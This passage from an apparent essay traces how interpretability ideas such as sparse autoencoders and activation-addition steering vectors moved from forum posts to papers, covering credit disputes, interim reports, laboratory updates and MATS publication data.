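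Neither test had an equivalent in the interim report, which had no baselines for its language model and no evidence about cause and effect. The researchers also measured what SAEs lose. When they replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. They released their code, and a training run took less than an hour on one graphics card, so people without a large budget could now use the method.

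The authors had already posted some of this in June and July, including the replications, features from a small language model and the first automated scores. Only about three and a half months passed between the first replication and the preprint, so posting along the way does not seem to have delayed the paper much.

### What Anthropic added

Bricken and colleagues studied a simpler model, with one layer and 512 neurons, much more thoroughly. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and concentrated on one with 4,096. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), by a co-author of the Cunningham paper, puts that team's training set at 10 million tokens, or 800 times less data.

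Anthropic's team also dealt with inactive dictionary entries by resetting them, at set points during training, to match data that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. The Cunningham team had not fixed this problem, and it had spoiled many of their attempts to interpret neurons.

One new finding was that features reappear across models. The researchers trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point and looked for each feature's closest match there. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They also found that features split as a dictionary grows. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three responded to base64 that contained readable text, which showed that the method could find features nobody had been looking for.

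Readers could check such claims themselves because Anthropic published an interactive browser for the features in 90 dictionaries. The article also included an appendix with advice on training. It had 24 authors, compared with five for the Cunningham paper.

### How the later authors gave credit

Both groups credited the interim report prominently. Cunningham and colleagues say that it "motivated" their work. Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey's team "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach". They add that Anthropic was exploring that approach as only one of several options at the time.

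This is generous treatment for an unreviewed post, especially from a larger competitor, but some details are wrong. Anthropic's article says that Sharkey's team worked on a one-layer transformer, but the model had six layers. The Cunningham paper's reference list dates the report to 2023 instead of 2022. Neither error does much harm, though the second makes a nine-month lead look shorter.

Readers confused the order of publication more seriously. When forum members reviewed the best posts of 2022, one reviewer mistook the interim report for a reproduction of Anthropic's results, which were published ten months after the report. Sharkey pointed this out, and the reviewer apologised and said they were now more impressed. The mistake is easy to make when most people first learn about a method through its best-known version.

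### Did the post cause the later work?

The post almost certainly led the Cunningham team to SAEs. They say so in their paper, they had replicated the post, and they worked under one of the people who wrote it. They might have come to SAEs by another route, since *Toy Models of Superposition* had already suggested dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues write that Anthropic's earlier article motivated the Cunningham project, while the Cunningham team name the post. Both can be right, since Anthropic posed the problem and the post persuaded the team that a simple solution was worth trying.

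The case for an effect on Anthropic is weaker, because Anthropic was plainly working toward SAEs before it could have learned about them from the forums. In a comment under the interim report, Hume, an author of both Anthropic articles, wrote that Anthropic had "been working on very similar things", also with autoencoders. The comment probably dates from within a few weeks of the post, since Sharkey's replies in the same discussion refer to the next round of experiments, done in January and February 2023, as still to come. *Towards Monosemanticity* credits Hume with leading an early version of the project.

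The post may still have changed how quickly Anthropic adopted sparse autoencoders. *Toy Models* had set out three strategies: build models without superposition, use dictionary learning to find the features afterwards, or combine the two. Anthropic pursued all three. It gave up on the first after training models whose neurons mostly fired one at a time and finding that they were still polysemantic. Standard dictionary learning also had problems. A public demonstration that the simplest method worked, at least on toy data, would have been useful to a team considering several approaches.

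If the interim report influenced Anthropic, it most likely did so through Bricken. The report thanks him for comments, so he had seen the work before it was posted. An appendix builds on an earlier paper of his about noise and sparsity, so his work had also influenced the report. He later replicated the toy results, and the contributions list says he was the first on the Anthropic team to implement SAEs and argue for them. This doesn't prove that the report persuaded him, and he may well have favoured SAEs already.

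Hume's comment gives more direct evidence of a smaller effect. He wrote that Anthropic had not looked at any of the report's three signs for choosing a dictionary size. *Towards Monosemanticity* later discusses inactive entries at length and mentions MMCS, although Anthropic could have thought to look at inactive entries on its own.

The two designs are a poor guide to who influenced whom. Anthropic's SAE uses separate matrices for the encoder and decoder, as the interim report did. The Cunningham team, which Sharkey supervised, mostly used one matrix for both, so on design alone its work would seem less closely related to the interim report than Anthropic's.

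The two later projects were not independent either. Adam Jermyn, one of the five core contributors to Anthropic's article, gave feedback on drafts of the Cunningham paper, and Anthropic thanked Cunningham, Ewart, Smith and Huben for comments on its article. Their agreement is evidence that the method works on different models and different parts of a model, but the two teams did not reach it in isolation. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* says that both projects followed the interim report's lead, but that its author does not know how directly the report inspired Anthropic.

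Sharkey estimates that the post gained the research agenda "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress", or about three days at the low end. Sharkey has an interest in the answer, but the range is modest for a post with a nine-month head start, and it fits the dates. If Anthropic would have published in October 2023 anyway, people who only read papers and articles from large laboratories heard about SAEs at most five weeks sooner because of the post. Forum readers gained nine months or more, but few of them used the time, and most of those few coauthored the same paper.

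The post gained four months only if it also sped up Anthropic's work. That is possible, but the evidence is mostly Anthropic's polite acknowledgment of the post.

It is harder to argue that the post slowed anything down. Its authors had little time for the project after December, so if they had insisted on writing a paper first, the result might have gone unpublished for most of 2023. Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results drew criticism at the time, and Sharkey offered the two follow-up projects as a partial defence. On this case alone, the defence seems fair. The worst harm Sharkey identified was that the figure of 100,000 features may have discouraged some people from trying the method on larger models.

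### Who caused the surge?

Use of SAEs grew quickly after October 2023. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposed better ways to test SAEs and introduced them as a method that had "recently attracted much attention". Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Anthropic's article with setting off the follow-up work of 2024.

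In autumn 2023, two groups published nearly the same method within five weeks of each other, which allows an unusually close comparison. The Cunningham team released a preprint, code and models, and a major conference soon accepted the paper. Anthropic published a web article about a one-layer model it had trained itself. If academic form mattered most, one would expect the preprint to have set off the rush.

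Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, published *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* in 2023. He released two trained SAEs with it, so others could try SAEs without first training their own, along with a tutorial and some rough training code. A significant fraction of the features in his own one-layer model made sense, but more than half almost never activated, and nearly all of these shared a single encoder direction that he could not interpret.

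Anthropic had discussed its preliminary results with Nanda and invited him to comment, so his choice doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. Few forum authors can arrange for an expert to replicate their work in time for its release, or pay for 8 billion training examples and an interactive browser. Some of these advantages made the research better as well as more visible.

The method explains little of the surge, since it barely changed. In 2024, Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) described the design as almost identical to the one both teams had used eight months earlier. The new work differed in scale, which the forum groups could not have matched.

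Links to the interim report support the same conclusion. Sixteen forum posts linked to it in the nine and a half months before Anthropic's article (about 1.7 a month), and eight in the six and a half months after it (about 1.2 a month), even though interest in SAEs was growing quickly. The method was less than a year old, whereas methods tend to lose links to their first source after they become established. Most new users had probably learned about SAEs from Anthropic's article or the Cunningham paper and had no reason to look for earlier work.

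Hoagy Cunningham, one of the forum's early users, also joined Anthropic. In January 2025, he co-wrote a note on how to train SAEs, which appeared in the same collection as Jermyn and Gurnee's work on English and French.

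## Case history: steering vectors and a dispute over credit

Steering vectors went from a post to a preprint faster than SAEs did. In May 2023, Alex Turner and four colleagues showed on the forums that they could change the output of GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, by adding a vector to its residual stream. They released a preprint about three months later, in August. Subramani and colleagues had already steered a small GPT-2 with added vectors in 2022, but they had to train each vector separately, while Turner's team could make one from two short prompts.

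In April 2024, a post using the same family of methods started a public argument over whether its authors had given earlier researchers enough credit.

### How activation addition works

Turner's team called the method activation addition. To make a model talk about weddings, for example, a researcher does the following:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". If one is shorter, add spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
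2. Run the model on each prompt and save the residual stream just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set of numbers from the first. The result is the steering vector.
4. Multiply it by a number that sets the strength.
5. Run the model on the user's text as far as the chosen layer, add the scaled vector to the stream at the first few tokens, and let the model continue.

In symbols:

*new hₗ = hₗ + c · (h₊ − h₋)*

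Here *hₗ* is the stream entering layer *l* for the user's text, *h₊* and *h₋* are the streams for the two prompts at the same layer, and *c* is the strength.

As an invented example, suppose the stream has only two numbers per token. The first prompt gives (3, 1) and the second gives (1, 1), so the steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). At a strength of 4, the researcher adds (8, 0), which turns (2, 5) from a user's prompt into (10, 5). The second number doesn't change because it was the same for both prompts.

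Turner's team gave GPT-2-XL the text "I went up to my friend and said" with and without the wedding vector, which they applied before layer 20 of 48 at a strength of 4. Without the vector, the model continued with an apology for not being able to help. One of the steered continuations began, "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season."

Subtracting a second prompt matters in practice. When the team added a vector for "Love" alone, the output was not very loving, but "Love" minus "Hate" worked well. The right strength was hard to predict. The wedding vector produced broken text at a strength of 100, whereas a vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave fluent text at 2,000, and the team said they didn't know why.

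### What the post tested

Much of the post consists of examples that the team picked. For most examples, they generated three outputs and showed the best one, but for the example at the top of the post, they chose from 30. They disclosed this and released notebooks so that readers could see the full results. They also reported that they had not found a vector that made GPT-2-XL speak French after about an hour of trying, and that they couldn't give the model conditional instructions, such as following a particular word with a set phrase.

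As a control, the team also added a random vector of the same size as the anger vector. The output changed little, which suggests that the vector's direction mattered and not just the size of the disturbance. They also tried adding only the difference between the two words' embeddings, before any layer had processed them. This barely affected the tone, so much of the effect must have depended on processing in the earlier layers.

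The researchers measured perplexity to check for side effects. A wedding vector improved GPT-2-XL's predictions of text about weddings without worsening its predictions on other subjects. Putting the word "wedding" in the prompt instead helped less with wedding text and worsened predictions on other subjects more.

This was much more testing than nostalgebraist had done for the logit lens, and a reader could reasonably have believed that the method worked on GPT-2-XL. But the team had tested only that one fairly old model, and had compared their method only with prompting.

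### What readers did with it

Readers tried the method and reported their results in the comments. One solved the French problem on the smallest GPT-2 by translating three random Wikipedia sentences, making versions that switched from English to French partway through, and adding the difference between the mixed sentences and the English originals. When the team tried this on GPT-2-XL, the model switched to French fairly quickly, but its French made little sense. The 56 added vectors probably drowned out more than 90% of what the affected part of the stream had contained.

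Another reader got the method working on Meta's newer Llama-7B model, and a third added it to a tool for studying agents that play simple grid games. These projects were small, but they were uptake by outsiders, who needed little more than the team's notebooks.

A reader reported that a reading group at Google DeepMind had just discussed the post and that "people were confused why it's not on arxiv". Researchers there had evidently found the forum post and taken it seriously, but they also expected a paper. The team replied that one was on the way, with help from Gavin Leech, who had not worked on the post.

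One commenter said they would have taken many pairs of prompts, averaged the differences, and added the result at every position in the new text. A later paper popularized a similar design. There is no sign that the idea came from the comment, and it could easily have come from elsewhere, since Turner's team had noted in the post that they had not yet tried averaging, and earlier work on images had used it.

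Some of the enthusiasm was premature. One commenter called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen, but before the end of May they ranked another technique above it. An academic reader thought people reacted this way partly because they didn't know the research literature, where people had been adding vectors to image models for years. This reader thought the team had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use, and that phrases such as "a new way of interacting with LLMs" could mislead people.

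The team had included a literature review, but in an appendix. A commenter, Dan H, complained that the post barely discussed a very similar method, which adds differences between a model's weights (its permanent settings) rather than between its activations. A forum moderator disagreed and pointed out that the review covered more papers than Dan H had noticed. Awkward formatting had hidden some of them. Turner moved material out of the footnotes, added a paragraph on the method and thanked the academic reader for comments that would improve the planned paper.

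The paper contains a table comparing activation addition with the method Dan H had asked about, so the comments may have had some effect, though a conference referee would very likely have made the same request.

### What the later versions added

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues developed the post into a paper, *Activation Addition* (2023). Their forum announcement, *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, described the new material as "a few systematic tests". One measured how much steering slows a model down. The team also tested their method on a large collection of web pages and on questions from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts.

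For the web-page test, Turner and colleagues drew a larger sample of 300,000 documents, half of which contained wedding-related words. They confirmed that the vector improved predictions mainly where weddings were relevant. They also tried the vector at every layer. At the best one, more than 90% of the outputs were about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. On 29,774 ConceptNet sentences, steering made almost no difference to the model's answers on unrelated subjects.

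The team kept revising the preprint. In one revision, retitled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), they claimed the best results to date on two tasks, making text less toxic and turning negative text positive. (A revised preprint keeps its original date.) In a version for ICLR 2025, they withdrew this claim. By then they had compared activation addition with several rivals on a newer Llama model:

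| Test | No steering | Activation addition | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on a standard set of prompts (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| Toxicity on posts from an abusive message board (lower is better) | 0.323 | 0.305 | 0.205 |
| Positive film reviews continued negatively (higher is better) | 0.207 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Negative film reviews continued positively (higher is better) | 0.200 | 0.349 | 0.459 |

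Activation addition worked in every row, but the best rival method worked better. Activation addition also made the text less fluent. On the message-board posts, it raised perplexity from 19.3 to 48.0, while no rival raised it above 22.8. On the film reviews, activation addition did beat prompting for the opposite sentiment, which succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

The ICLR version used Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, so at least 14 months passed between the post and this comparison. The earlier revision claimed to preserve performance on other tasks, but the new abstract says "sometimes preserving". None of the commenters in May 2023 had run a test that could have shown that performance was only sometimes preserved. Leech's website, which still lists the paper as a preprint, records 190 hours for his contribution alone, or nearly five working weeks.

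The version of steering that first won academic recognition was contrastive activation addition, a project from the MATS program. In December 2023, seven months after the post, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over many pairs:

*steering vector = average over all pairs of (h₊ − h₋)*

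Each pair contains a positive and a negative example of some behaviour, such as a factual answer and a made-up one. The two examples also differ in accidental ways, such as wording, and averaging across pairs cancels most of these differences. Turner's team had changed only a few positions, but Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They also moved from GPT-2 to Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained to hold conversations.

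Their evaluation used multiple-choice questions about the model's behaviour. This makes the effect of steering easier to measure than in the original post, where the team often counted wedding words or judged the tone by eye. With fixed answers, a researcher can record how much each one's probability changes with the steering strength, without having to pick out the best examples.

The Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper at its main conference in August 2024, and its archive lists an Outstanding Paper Award and a Senior Area Chair award for Rimsky and colleagues. Rimsky and Panickssery are the same person, recorded under two surnames. The paper therefore appears both under Panickssery's name and as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), so formal publication can also make credit harder to trace.

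The award shows that an idea from a forum post could get through peer review and do well there in about 15 months. It does not settle how reliable the method is, and *Steering off Course* (2025) later found that steering methods did nothing for many models.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the post. Turner, the last author of the prize-winning paper, is the only one of its six authors who also wrote the post, and he could have told the other five about the method without publishing anything. The post's clearer effect was to let strangers use the method about three months earlier than they otherwise would have, since the preprint came out in August. The post probably didn't delay the preprint much, because the team could reuse most of the experiments and the literature review.

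### The dispute over the refusal post

In April 2024, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso, Neel Nanda and others published a forum post that they labelled a preview of a forthcoming paper. They reported that whether a chat model refuses a request depends largely on a single direction in its activations. The post included citation instructions but no section on related work.

Andy Zou and Dan H, who co-wrote a 2023 paper on representation engineering, a set of techniques for reading and steering models, objected in the comments. Zou, whose comments appeared through Dan H's account, wrote that one section of their paper showed "exactly this", as did a demonstration in the paper's code. In a reply that Dan H lightly edited, Zou added that knowingly leaving out such closely related experiments would generally count as plagiarism or citation misconduct, although norms for blog posts are weaker. Zou and Dan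 H also said that people on both projects had discussed the earlier work months before.

The post's authors rejected the charge of duplication. They said they had drawn on the earlier paper and had read the section in question carefully before writing. They thought the section dealt with a different result and covered only one model. They had not known about the demonstration, which used one prompt on one model and did not appear in the paper. They offered to discuss the matter on a call.

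By 29 April, they had apologised for leaving out the citation, added a related-work section that cited the earlier paper and many others, and removed the instructions for citing the post. They still disputed that the two pieces of work were the same. After Nanda publicly agreed that the earlier paper was highly relevant and promised to cite it, the critics wrote that this would resolve the situation if the coverage was fair.

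The argument was bad-tempered. According to the post's authors, the sentence "This should be cited" was added to Zou's first comment only after they had replied to it, which made their reply look like a refusal to cite. The critics complained that readers had quickly voted one of their comments down to −18, and Dan H said he got this reaction almost every time he raised academic standards on the site. One bystander, who knew all the post's authors, thought both sides were assuming bad faith. The bystander said the critics had improved the post and deserved thanks instead of downvotes, but that testing an idea in a new way and on larger models was valuable original work.

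The charge of duplication seems too strong, since a demonstration on one prompt doesn't show whether the effect holds in general. The complaint about the citation seems justified, and would have been even if the overlap had been smaller.

The preprint, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, followed in June 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for its main track that year. The dispute does not appear to have slowed the work or kept people from reading it.

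### What looser norms cost

The strongest evidence that the forum's norms hurt earlier researchers comes from the people who wrote the post. They explained that they had always planned a related-work section for the paper and would have cited the earlier work there, but they overlooked crediting it when they wrote up the same project for the forum.

One commenter, a researcher who had posted related work, argued that people should be free to share updates on the forums without a complete literature review. Dan H agreed, as long as they did not also expect others to cite their posts. Otherwise, he argued, researchers would have a reason to publish daily notes just to claim ideas first. The post's authors more or less accepted this distinction when they removed their citation instructions. Turner's team had also suggested a citation for their post in 2023, but they had included a literature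 review.

The open comments limited the damage by getting the earlier paper credited within days. Without them, readers would probably have waited about two months, until the preprint, to see that credit. A preprint has no comment section, and referees usually request missing citations months after it starts circulating. But a post tends to get much of its attention in its first few days, so many readers may have seen only the version without the citation.

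The correction also depended on the right people noticing. Dan H was already active on the forums and had criticised the steering post there a year earlier. An academic who never visited LessWrong might not have known the post existed, and would have had to find someone with an account or write to the authors privately. Critics also need some patience with the forums' voting.

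## Interim reports and the training programs that encourage them

When Arditi and colleagues previewed their refusal paper on the forums, they told readers that a fuller version was coming. Many interpretability posts include a similar notice. An interim report is a post that shares unfinished research and clearly labels it as unfinished. It normally also lists the authors' doubts and asks for corrections or collaborators. The doubts help readers find weak points, and the request makes it easier for strangers to point them out.

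Labeling a report "interim" takes no effort, and readers can ignore the label, as many did with the estimate of 100,000 features in the 2022 report on SAEs. The format's success depends on what happens after the post is published.

### The activation plateaus report

In July 2024, Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research posted *[Interim research report] Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), with advice from Jake Mendel. He called it part report and part proposal, and said he especially wanted comments "finding mistakes or trivial explanations for these results". He planned to spend the next three months on the project with a team from LASR Labs, a program in which small groups do AI safety research. He invited anyone with similar plans to contact him.

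The project started from the theory that features in superposition interfere with each other, and that the errors could grow from layer to layer unless the network corrects them. Heimersheim drew two predictions from this. The first was that small changes to a real activation would barely affect the output, so each real activation would sit on a "plateau". The second was that a change along a feature's direction would take effect sooner than a change of the same size in a random direction.

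He tested both on the smallest GPT-2, using ten-token snippets of web text. As in steering, he added a direction to the residual stream, here at the last token just before the second layer. He then measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

To study the plateaus, he compared real activations with artificial ones made of random numbers with the same averages and correlations. He pushed both in random directions. When he rotated the activations without changing their length, the output hardly changed until about 40 degrees for real activations but started to change at once for artificial ones.

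The test of directions was harder to design because nobody has a list of GPT-2's true features. Heimersheim instead moved each activation towards one from an unrelated piece of text, and compared this with moving it towards an artificial activation. The output changed sooner when he moved towards the real activation. He concluded that both predictions held, but warned that the plateaus might only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly when its activations are unlike any it normally produces.

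A commenter called Lawrence supplied the kind of explanation he had asked for. Similar texts produce slightly different activations, so a model that handles them all correctly has to give much the same output despite small differences, which alone would create plateaus. And in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with any direction the model uses to read information, so random changes should do little. Because neither argument depends on superposition, Lawrence saw the results mostly as a check that the measuring techniques worked.

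Heimersheim agreed that the experiments could not show whether superposition was present, and said he had assumed it was. But he thought Lawrence had explained only why a good model would ignore small changes, not how. In a further test, he changed the twelfth layer instead of the second, and the difference between the two kinds of direction disappeared, so it probably did not come from the final conversion of activations into probabilities. He still thought the model corrected errors in some way, though not necessarily the way the theory described.

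That weakens the claim from evidence for a particular theory to evidence for some kind of error correction. The change appears only in the comments, and the summary at the top of the post still states that both predictions hold.

Heimersheim himself found the more damaging problem, with a new collaborator. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) called his earlier directions flawed because each one subtracts the original activation. For example, if the original is (10, 0) and the target is (0, 10), the direction between them is (−10, 10), and a step halfway along it gives (5, 5). A halfway step removes half of what the model was representing, whatever the target is.

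They replaced these directions with the difference between two unrelated activations, which leaves out the original. In tests on about 2 million tokens, the gap between real and artificial directions nearly disappeared. In September 2024, after a short lag of about two months, Heimersheim added a note to the July post saying that he was now less confident in the result about directions. More work on the same question had revealed the flaw, which an open request for mistakes had not, since Lawrence's comment did not mention it.

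Apparently nobody wrote up the report's July results as a paper as they stood, but two papers built on them within about three months. Lee and Heimersheim posted their work on the forums in September and released it as a paper in October. The limitations section still calls the paper "this post", so they can't have rewritten much.

The LASR Labs team wrote the other paper. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations out of SAE features and moved real activations towards them in 100 small steps. They recorded the step at which the model's final layer changed fastest:

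| Target of the change | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 |
| SAE features, matched for frequency and for the angles between them | 43.5 |
| SAE features, matched for frequency only | 49.6 |
| Random numbers | 52.5 |

The carefully matched activations behaved almost like real ones, which suggests that an activation is more than a loose bag of features. But they had weaker plateaus around them than real activations did. This counts somewhat against Heimersheim's proposal, which had predicted plateaus around real activations that he adjusted by adding or removing a few SAE features. (The team built whole activations from features, which is a harder test.)

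The team also kept the directions that subtract the original activation, so some of the differences in the table may come from the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim had just described. If so, a mistake in an interim report had passed into a paper by the time the report's author corrected it.

Heimersheim co-authored both papers, so they are weak evidence of uptake by outsiders. The July post included no code, and when he uploaded the notebooks in 2025, he recommended using his newer code instead. Other forum posts were still linking to the report in March 2026, but it seems to have spread mainly through people who worked with him.

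### A sprint report on Gemma 9B

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, which Caples, Nainani and colleagues published on 10 January 2025, describes work that began as a short research sprint in the training phase of Neel Nanda's part of the MATS program. They labelled it an interim report and included a notebook that readers could run in a browser.

They wanted to find circuits, small sets of components that are enough for a model to do a particular task. An earlier method by Marks and colleagues placed three SAEs at every layer, which for a model with 80 layers means 240 of them. Caples and colleagues used only four, about ten layers apart in the residual stream. They gave each SAE feature an on-off switch and trained the switches to turn off as many features as possible without hurting performance. They scored the result by its faithfulness:

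*faithfulness = performance of the circuit ÷ performance of the whole model*

Performance here means the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. One circuit with fewer than 20 features reached 95% faithfulness. On every task tested, the switches gave smaller or more faithful circuits than the usual method of scoring each feature separately.

Their best evidence that a circuit was meaningful came from a programming task. Gemma had to predict what Python prints when someone looks up a name in a list of names and ages. If the name is missing, the right answer is an error message. The circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated words, so the team guessed that Gemma would answer wrongly if they swapped the names and ages. The name would still appear in the list, but Python would not find it when looking it up, so the error message would be correct. Gemma gave the start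 of an age a probability of 66% and the start of the error message less than 8%. This is one prompt, but the team had predicted the failure from the circuit.

They also acknowledged that the method shows which information the model needs but not where it computes that information. A name that the model reads at the start and uses at the end has to appear in all four SAEs, which clutters the circuit. They were unsure how many SAEs to use or where to put them, and planned to test this.

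One reader left a comment that resembled a referee's report. It noted that the team had not compared its few SAEs with a finer arrangement, and that an earlier paper, which the team had not cited, had already used learned switches to find circuits. The team agreed that the comparison was missing and thanked the commenter for the reference. The commenter, who had apologised in advance for the tone, later said that their first reaction had been too negative.

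Another reader found a bug while adapting the code for a different method. The program switches a feature off by replacing the feature's activation with an average over many texts, which it updates one text at a time. Each update should divide by the number of texts so far, but the code divided by the number of batches, so later texts counted for too much. In a simulation, the reader found that the error was zero on average but often large. They did not know how much it had affected the results.

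This is better checking than most papers get, and the reader could do it only because the code was public. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), a paper from a different project despite its title, promised to release its training code and full set of SAEs, but only after acceptance. But the Gemma report does not appear to have become a paper, so academic readers who would have trusted the comparison with older methods only after peer review have had only the post to cite.

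### Laboratory updates

Large laboratories also publish unfinished work. Anthropic's "Circuits Updates" are much like interim reports, and researchers have built on them despite the disclaimer comparing them to results shared at a lab meeting. In the April 2024 update, Jack Lindsey asked whether a model really uses the features that an SAE finds. He switched features off or doubled them in a small transformer and compared the damage with what other changes of the same size caused. Changing the features had more effect than changing random directions. Lindsey called the results preliminary and warned that random directions might be too weak a baseline.

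Heimersheim cited this experiment in July, as did both papers that followed his report. A short note had therefore helped shape a forum post and two papers within six months.

The same edition held advice that would be hard to sell to a conference. Anthropic's team dropped the rule that each feature's direction must keep a length of one, and put the length into the penalty instead:

*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)*

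Here *‖dᵢ‖* is the length of feature *i*'s direction, and *λ* replaces the earlier *α*. The penalty now grows with the direction's length, so stretching the direction no longer lowers the loss. The team thought this was probably their most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*, and with the new setup fewer than 1% of features were inactive at the end of training. They said they had not tested every change separately. Anyone training an SAE in 2024 could use this immediately, and delaying publication until a full study was ready would not have helped anyone.

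In another note, Chris Olah and three colleagues proposed an SAE that would also take into account how features affect the output. They did not expect to return to it for some months and suggested that someone else might investigate in the meantime. Ordinary papers also end with suggestions for future work, but they seldom include ideas at such an early stage.

Google DeepMind has used the forums for a similar purpose. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* is a set of short pieces on SAEs that did not meet the team's bar for a full paper. In one of them, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda decomposed the steering vectors that Turner's team had posted in 2023. They passed the prompt "Anger" through an SAE for GPT-2-XL and found a feature that clearly represented anger. It made up only 16% of the total feature activity, yet adding it alone produced more angry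 text than the original vector did for the same damage to the model's predictions.

Steering toward weddings was harder. A vector made from hand-picked features did worse than the original, although removing two features for blank spaces, which had come from padding the prompts, improved it. Conmy and Nanda also said that their SAE was not very good, since most of its features never activated. Mixed results like these rarely become a paper, but they are useful to anyone thinking of trying the same thing. The piece is also evidence of uptake for the steering post, because Conmy and Nanda sent readers there for an explanation of the method even though a paper on it already existed.

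The team's second update, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), again collected material that the team did not consider a good fit for a paper.

Both laboratories also publish full articles and can save their strongest work for them, so it would be unfair to count such notes as papers that failed to appear. A newcomer with one project can't do the same. People also read a laboratory's notes because of its name. Anthropic's readers were still citing a lab-meeting remark months later, which few trainees can expect.

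### What MATS and its mentors ask for

MATS takes about 120 fellows in each cohort and pairs them with about 100 mentors. Mentors have a good deal of freedom, so expectations for fellows vary. Nanda's advice is the most explicit. In 2025, he told newcomers to interpretability to spend no more than a month on the basics and then move to practice projects of one to five days. After a few weeks, he advised, they should work in sprints of one to two weeks, review each one when it ends, and switch to a new project unless the current one is going very well.

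He also told them to write up the sprints that went well and publish the results, because good public work is a newcomer's best credential for getting a job, a doctorate or a mentor. He said they should assume that an exciting result is probably false, admit its limitations and show that they haven't cherry-picked their examples.

Someone who follows Nanda's advice will soon have a small result, a list of its weaknesses and a career reason to publish it, which is most of what an interim report needs. But he recommends public write-ups in general, does not tell people to stop at a forum post, and wants them to work up to longer projects.

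MATS as an organisation focuses more on papers. Its 2026 analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, judges fellows by how many papers they go on to produce and how often other people cite those papers. For two recent cohorts, the best predictor was reviewers' score for each applicant's publication record, and MATS suggests keeping a similar score in its next selection round. The research listing on MATS's website gives dates and citation counts. None of these measures rewards a fellow for posting on the forums.

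MATS therefore seems to lead to interim reports more by giving many new researchers a short deadline, a mentor and computing power than by promoting such reports. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, for example, came from a team with unspent computing money near the end of the program. They used it to train SAEs for three of Google's Gemma models and released them in a post, warning that they had not tuned the settings much. Without the post, other researchers would probably have had to train their own.

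Other MATS projects end in papers. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which inspects all 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, acknowledges the program's support for part of the work. Outside MATS, Conjecture used the "interim report" label in 2022, and Heimersheim used it at Apollo Research.

### What the publication data show

MATS's data on what its alumni publish come from a tracker of papers and its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. The survey had 123 respondents, 106 of whom MATS could match to a cohort. The shares below come from both sources, with alumni who attended more than once counted under their latest cohort.

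| Latest cohort | Alumni in the tracker with a paper | Survey respondents who reported a publication |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| 5.1 | 19 of 25 (76%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 6.0 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| 6.1 | 31 of 33 (94%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 7.0 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| 7.1 | 37 of 46 (80%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| 8.0 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
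| 8.1 | 47 of 75 (63%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |

In the tracker, 203 of these 295 alumni (69%) have at least one paper. Cohort 9.0 is missing from the table because its fellows had only had about six months to publish. Of those 87 fellows, 12 had done so.

The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The 96 respondents in the table are about a third of the alumni in the tracker, so this bias could be large. It is clear in the two oldest cohorts, where every respondent had published, compared with about two thirds of the alumni in the tracker. The two sources agree closely for cohorts 6.0 to 7.1, but the survey could still be biased there, because the tracker is more recent and some people will have published in between.

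MATS's conclusion from the survey also conflicts with its own table. Research or technical skill comes first in the table, with 32 mentions, but MATS says alumni credited the program with improving their skills less often than with giving them connections and credentials. The counts are probably more reliable than that conclusion.

Neither source reports how many projects ended as forum posts. A fellow with one paper may have written it about something else and left the MATS project on LessWrong, and survey respondents may have counted posts as publications. Still, more than two thirds of these young researchers have written a paper, which would be surprising if posting made them give up on papers. The data suggest that few researchers publish only posts throughout their careers, though many individual projects may never become papers.

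### From interim report to paper

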